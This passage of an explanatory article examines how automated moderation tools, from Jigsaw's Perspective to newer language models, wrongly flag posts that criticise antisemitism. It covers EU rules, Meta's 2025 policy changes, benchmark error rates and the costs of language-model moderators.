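The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, regulates how platforms make and explain such decisions. A platform that removes a post or ranks it lower must normally tell the user why, and say whether it used automated tools. It must offer a free appeal that is supervised by qualified staff and not decided by software alone. It must also publish regular reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation. Small companies are exempt from the rules on appeals and reports.

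Under these rules, Tabarovsky would have been entitled to an explanation and an appeal. The duty to disclose when posts are ranked lower should also help critics who would otherwise never learn why their audience had shrunk. But the rule on appeals would not have restored the wampum belt post, because a person had decided that appeal wrongly.

A platform can also meet its duty to report error rates without revealing its mistakes on counter-speech. If 1% of its decisions concern counter-speech, it can get all of them wrong and still report 99% accuracy, as long as its other decisions are correct. The Oversight Board made the same point in its decision on the wampum belt post and asked Meta to measure how accurately it handled posts that condemn hate.

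Meta replied in January 2022 that it had no ready sample to test. Its software didn't identify posts that quoted hate for a permitted reason, and its reviewers didn't record why they left a post up, because that would take time away from other posts. The Board later wrote in its decision on the Ye video that Meta had carried out the recommendation, but it didn't give the error rates. Those rates would be much more useful to outsiders than an average over all posts.

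### Fewer wrong removals, more hate left up

In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would stop looking for less serious violations and act on them only after someone reported a post. The software would still search for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta also said it would require more confidence before removing a post, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

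The post showing the wampum belt might have stayed up under this policy, since nobody reported it. But Meta might still have removed it, because it had classed the phrase in the belt's title as violent speech, which it might still consider serious.

Meta later reported that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The drop doesn't show that Meta had become better at distinguishing hate from criticism, because a company that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake. Over the same period, Meta recorded small increases in bullying and in violent content.

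The case against the change is that it protects unreported hate along with unreported counter-speech. Reports depend on somebody objecting, and perhaps nobody will in a group where everyone shares the same conspiracy theory. In the German study's antisemitic channels, for example, almost all of the posts about antisemitism endorsed it.

The Stanford figures illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the site with 100 hateful comments and 300 replies switches from Perspective's identity attack score to its insult score, which flagged far fewer texts of both kinds. It would then flag about 13 replies instead of 63, but only 39 hateful comments instead of 67. The switch would therefore avoid flagging 50 replies but miss another 28 hateful comments. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful the 28 comments are and whether human reviewers would have cleared the 50 replies anyway.

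Some Jewish organisations have been wary of asking for less enforcement. Years before Meta's change, the World Jewish Congress told JTA that it hesitated to complain about excessive moderation of topics like Holocaust denial, because it cared more about platforms taking a strong stance against hate.

The Oversight Board has ruled against Meta both for removing posts it should have kept and for keeping posts it should have removed. In April 2025 it decided that Meta should have removed three posts supporting the previous summer's anti-immigrant riots in Britain. The Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* reports that the Board also asked Meta to assess how the January changes affected human rights.

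Meta has another option that doesn't require it to leave more hate up. Its cross-check programme gives some users' posts extra review before Meta removes them. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the teams behind the programme asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend it to more users. Extra review costs more than a higher threshold, and the wampum belt case shows that a second reader can repeat the first one's mistake. But it gives a critic's post another chance without automatically giving one to the hateful post it answers.

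## After Perspective: language models as moderators

Perspective goes offline after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people now need a standalone toxicity tool. It offers no direct help with moving to another service. It stopped taking access requests in February 2026, so only researchers who already have access can still run the tests that the German study left undone.

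In 140 of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, researchers used Perspective as a measuring instrument, for example to track incivility online or to grade language models. Those results depend on when the researchers ran the service, because Jigsaw retrained it without announcing the change. The retraining changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark.

### What researchers can still check

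The German finding comes from the version of Perspective that ran in 2022. From January, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to score the posts with any version. The published medians will remain, but nobody will be able to compare the affirmative tweets with the critical ones unless Mihaljević and Steffen kept each post's score.

Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores of 5.9 million texts. The German antisemitism corpus isn't on their list. The scores don't indicate stance, so the archive helps only where someone has labelled the texts for stance.

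HateCheck is on the list, and its labels separate denouncements from hateful statements, so researchers can work out how often a hateful statement outscored a denouncement. The published accuracies don't show this for most pairs. But HateCheck's English sentences don't cover Jews. To study antisemitism, researchers would have to search the archived German datasets for posts about Jews and label their stance. They can do that after the closure, because most of the texts remain available elsewhere and only the scores are irreplaceable.

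### How the errors can outlast the service

Perspective's mistakes may also persist in language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that some developers, including Google and DeepMind, score their training text with Perspective and drop whatever it flags, and that Cohere has used a related method. Other researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers, then evaluated those classifiers with Perspective.

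Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and Perspective flags it. A filter then removes the sentence from the training text. If it still appears elsewhere as a training example, it is labeled "toxic". A classifier that learns to flag it is then scored as correct, because the grader also wrongly flags it.

How much this matters for counter-speech is unclear. At the rates in the Stanford experiments, a filter using the toxicity score would remove 63 of 100 hateful statements but 20 of 100 replies, so criticism would make up a larger share of what remained. Perspective flagged more than four fifths of the denouncements in HateCheck, and a filter that did the same would leave a model few short examples to learn from. Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on qualitative evidence and don't measure the effect on any model.

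Detoxify, the most popular free substitute, is more directly connected to Perspective because its developers trained it on data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran. In their documentation, they warn that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

### From averaged labels to written policies

A classifier like Perspective learns its standard from thousands of rated comments. If a newspaper wants to exempt criticism of antisemitism, it has to collect new ratings and retrain the model. A language model can instead receive the rule along with each comment, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) explain in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. The newspaper could write that commenters may quote an antisemitic claim in order to reject it.

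This lets the person who writes the rules specify how the model should treat stance. The model may still misapply those rules, and associations it learned in training may still affect its decisions.

The first replacements for Perspective in this field were the older kind of detector, trained on example comments. *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* describes two, both trained on English comments from the Berlin project, about a tenth of which were antisemitic. One was a BERT-type model that anybody can run, and the other was OpenAI's larger GPT-3.5.

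They measured the results with F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged comments that really are antisemitic, with recall, the share of antisemitic comments that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The BERT-type detector had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.65, which gives an F1 of 0.70. Among 1,000 comments, 100 of them antisemitic, it would find 65 of the antisemitic comments and wrongly flag 22 others. GPT-3.5 would find 79 and wrongly flag about 25.

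| F1 for antisemitic texts | BERT-type detector | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New comments from the same corpus | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Comments on two events missing from the training data | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Tweets from another research project | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Both detectors did worse on tweets that another team collected and labelled. That team used the slur "ZioNazi" as a search term, and 529 of its 1,250 antisemitic tweets contained it. The slur appeared only about 20 times in the whole English part of the Berlin corpus. The other team's annotators also looked at the context of each tweet, which was not part of the detectors' input.

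These figures don't measure how the detectors classify criticism of antisemitism. The Berlin annotators gave counter-speech its own label, but the chapter reports no separate error rate for it. F1 would still be 0.70 even if all 22 false alarms in the example were criticism of antisemitism.

### Giving a model the definition of antisemitism

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) used eight freely available language models without training them further. They gave the models the IHRA definition and asked them to classify 11,315 tweets from a later version of the same collection.

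Their best prompt has five steps. The model splits up the post, looks for sarcasm, criticism or quotation, and considers whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it. It then compares the post with the definition and judges the author's attitude to Jews. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, reached an F1 of 0.73 on the tweets the Berlin researchers had used, slightly above the 0.70 those researchers got with their trained GPT-3.5.

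The researchers then removed one step at a time. Performance dropped most without the steps about sarcasm and criticism, about promotion or awareness, and about the author's attitude. Removing the comparison with the IHRA definition may have helped most of the models, though the definition stayed in the prompt. These results are good evidence that asking about stance improves antisemitism detection, but they don't show how many tweets criticizing antisemitism the models still flagged, because the dataset only labels tweets as antisemitic or not.

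The models did flag some criticism of antisemitism. Patel and colleagues read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. In one, which the models labelled antisemitic, the writer mocks conspiracy theorists by pretending to be shocked that George Soros might not control all Jews. Most of the false alarms involved offensive language or stereotypes, but most of the antisemitism that the models missed was in quotations and news-style posts. Instructing the models to be more lenient towards quotations could therefore cause them to miss more antisemitism.

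*Testing Next-Generation AI to Better Detect Antisemitism* describes a 2025 test of three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2, by the advocacy group Blue Square Alliance. The group's staff wrote the prompt and labelled about 450 posts, 37% of them as antisemitic. The models scored between 0.89 and 0.92 on "weighted F1", which the group compares with 0.69 to 0.77 in earlier research.

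That comparison is misleading. Weighted F1 averages the scores for antisemitic and harmless posts in proportion to their numbers, and harmless posts are usually easier to classify. The earlier figures appear to cover only antisemitic texts. Under weighted F1, the two Berlin detectors would score 0.94 and 0.95 on their own test data, higher than any of the newer models.

For antisemitic posts alone, the newer models had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the trained GPT-3.5, but F1 also rises when antisemitic posts are more common. Gemini, which scored highest, found 88% of the antisemitic posts and, judging by its precision of 0.91, wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. On a site where one comment in ten is antisemitic, these rates would give an F1 of about 0.75, close to GPT-3.5's score. The two sets of texts may also differ in difficulty, so we can't tell which model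 is better.

The published figures imply that the three models each flagged between 5% and 9% of the harmless posts. Blue Square Alliance doesn't report how many of those posts criticised antisemitism.

### What a good F1 hides

Two models with the same F1 can treat critics very differently. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model trained to follow written policies and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a public hate speech dataset, both had an F1 of 84%. For every 100 hateful texts, CoPE would find 88 and raise 22 false alarms, while GPT-4o would find 78 and raise about eight. A site worried about silencing critics would probably prefer GPT-4o because it raises fewer false alarms, a difference that the F1 scores don't show.

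HateCheck measures mistakes on counter-speech separately, and several language models did badly on it. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, gave GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and tested it on the English and multilingual versions of HateCheck. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three freely available models, averaged over several definitions.

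| Share of denouncements wrongly flagged | Those that quote hate | Those that refer to hate |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, English | 84% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 59% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5, German | 79% | 67% |
| Llama-3, English | 94% | 80% |
| Flan-T5, English | 85% | 69% |
| Mistral, English | 77% | 42% |

Llama-3 made about as many of these mistakes as Perspective. GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 99.7 out of 100 for hateful English sentences but wrongly flagged about half of the English denouncements. It did much worse in German, where the sentences also cover Jews. Its overall German score was lower for sentences about Jews than for those about any other group, although Das and colleagues don't break down the denouncement results by group.

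In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested much newer models on the English HateCheck, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested Jev, a "decision model" that takes a text and a question, picks one of the permitted answers and gives each answer a score. They report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless sentences, but no separate result for counter-speech.

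We can still use a model's macro-F1 to work out the most denouncements it could have misclassified. The 3,728 sentences include 314 denouncements. If the model made mistakes only on these, its macro-F1 would determine how many it got wrong. If it also made other mistakes, it must have misclassified fewer denouncements to get the same score.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Most denouncements it can have wrongly flagged |
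|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 26% |
| Jev | 0.960 | 40% |
| CoPE | 0.936 | 62% |

GPT-6 Sol therefore did better than GPT-3.5, whatever its exact error rate. Despite its nearly perfect overall score, it may have misclassified almost no denouncements or one in four. Wang and Song's results suggest that at least one recent model still makes these mistakes.

The newer models' HateCheck scores may be inflated. The definition they received listed counter-speech as harmless, and HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may have been in their training data. The models did worse on real posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the posts labeled hateful, but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. GPT-6 Sol flagged 78% of the posts labeled hateful, and 64% of its flags matched the labels.

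None of these tests gives a false positive rate for texts critical of antisemitism. The best evidence on that is still from the Stanford experiments, where GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jews. Current models probably do better, but a site that plans to use one for German comments would have to test this itself.

### Policies that models apply unevenly

Rewriting the prompt removed most of GPT-4's false flags in the Stanford experiments. Prompt changes don't always work so well with other models and datasets. Paschalides and colleagues compared results with and without a written definition in 28 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the definition clearly improved agreement with the human labels in eight combinations, clearly reduced it in eight and had an inconclusive effect in the other twelve.

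The definition still changed up to 28% of a model's decisions. In one case, it changed a small model's decisions on 21% of the texts, correcting 7% and making 14% wrong. Even CoPE, a model trained to follow policies, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition. However, some of those labels may not follow the written definition, so a model could score lower by applying it correctly.

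Splitting the policy into separate questions also gave mixed results. Paschalides and colleagues asked questions such as whether a text targeted a group and whether it was abusive, then combined the answers by a fixed rule. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this clearly helped in six of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. One dataset's rule required the abuse to be intentional. On that dataset, Laya, another decision model, often labeled the abuse in hateful texts as unintentional, and the share of hateful texts it detected dropped from 55% to 28%.

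This is consistent with the success of the five-step prompt, in which Patel and colleagues let the model weigh its observations before giving one verdict. Under a fixed rule, a single wrong answer can decide the outcome. But separate answers let moderators see whether the model flagged a critic for the topic or for the intent it attributed to them.

Showing a model past moderation decisions may work better than giving it more rules. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev the five most similar cases that moderators had already decided, and its judgments generally improved, but Laya mostly just became more willing or less willing to flag posts. A site could include cases in which its moderators cleared criticism of antisemitism, which would supply the contrast that Perspective's training data lacked. Mazzoni and Failla didn't test this on counter-speech.

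### What it costs

Perspective was free and usually responded in about a tenth of a second. In the HateCheck test, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 texts and took 1.4 seconds for a typical text. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.12 and took 0.8 seconds, and Jev cost about $0.03 and took 0.3 seconds.

A newspaper with 10,000 comments a day would pay about $12 a day for GPT-6 Sol or 33 cents for Jev. These estimates are based on HateCheck's sentences, which are very short, so real comments would cost somewhat more, but either model would still be cheap compared with a moderator's wages. At the 500 million requests a day that Jigsaw reported for Perspective in 2021, GPT-6 Sol would cost about $590,000 a day.

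Sites can save money by using a cheap model for the easy cases and a better one for the rest. When Paschalides and colleagues passed the texts that Laya classified with the least confidence to GPT-6 Sol, the results improved on all three datasets they tried. But if the cheap model flagged a post denouncing antisemitism with high confidence, the error would stand, because the post would not be passed to the better model.

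Asking a model about the same tweet repeatedly is less worthwhile. When Patel and colleagues took a majority vote over 30 runs per tweet, the best F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.73.

Smaller models can also fail to give a usable verdict. In the same study, this happened with Gemma 12B in about 15% of cases, because it either refused or answered with something like "potentially". The five-step prompt nearly eliminated refusals, but a site still needs a rule for posts that get no verdict. If it hides them until someone can review them, a refusal has the same effect on a critic as a false flag.

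### Replies without their conversation

Most of these tests leave out the text that a reply responds to. Blue Square Alliance excluded replies from its test, although much counter-speech consists of replies. We therefore can't tell from the test's high scores how the models would handle an argument in the comments under a news article.

Context can change the verdict in either direction. Blue Square Alliance gives the example "Of course they did", which seems neutral alone but could endorse an antisemitic comment above it. A critic might write "So the Rothschilds did it, did they?" under the same comment. Without the thread, a model or even a person may take the sarcasm for an accusation.

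Becker and colleagues, of the Berlin project, suggest that detectors might do better if they analyzed whole discussions instead of single comments. This is easier with language models than it was with Perspective because they can process long threads. Blue Square Alliance has begun testing prompts that include the parent comment and information about the author. The benefit is uncertain, since Jigsaw's earlier classifiers didn't seem to improve when given context.

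Using context to moderate also creates a privacy risk. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to consider who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, partly so that it can tell counter-speech from attacks. They acknowledge that such a system would hold more personal data about writers and their targets, some of whom are the people a leak could harm most.
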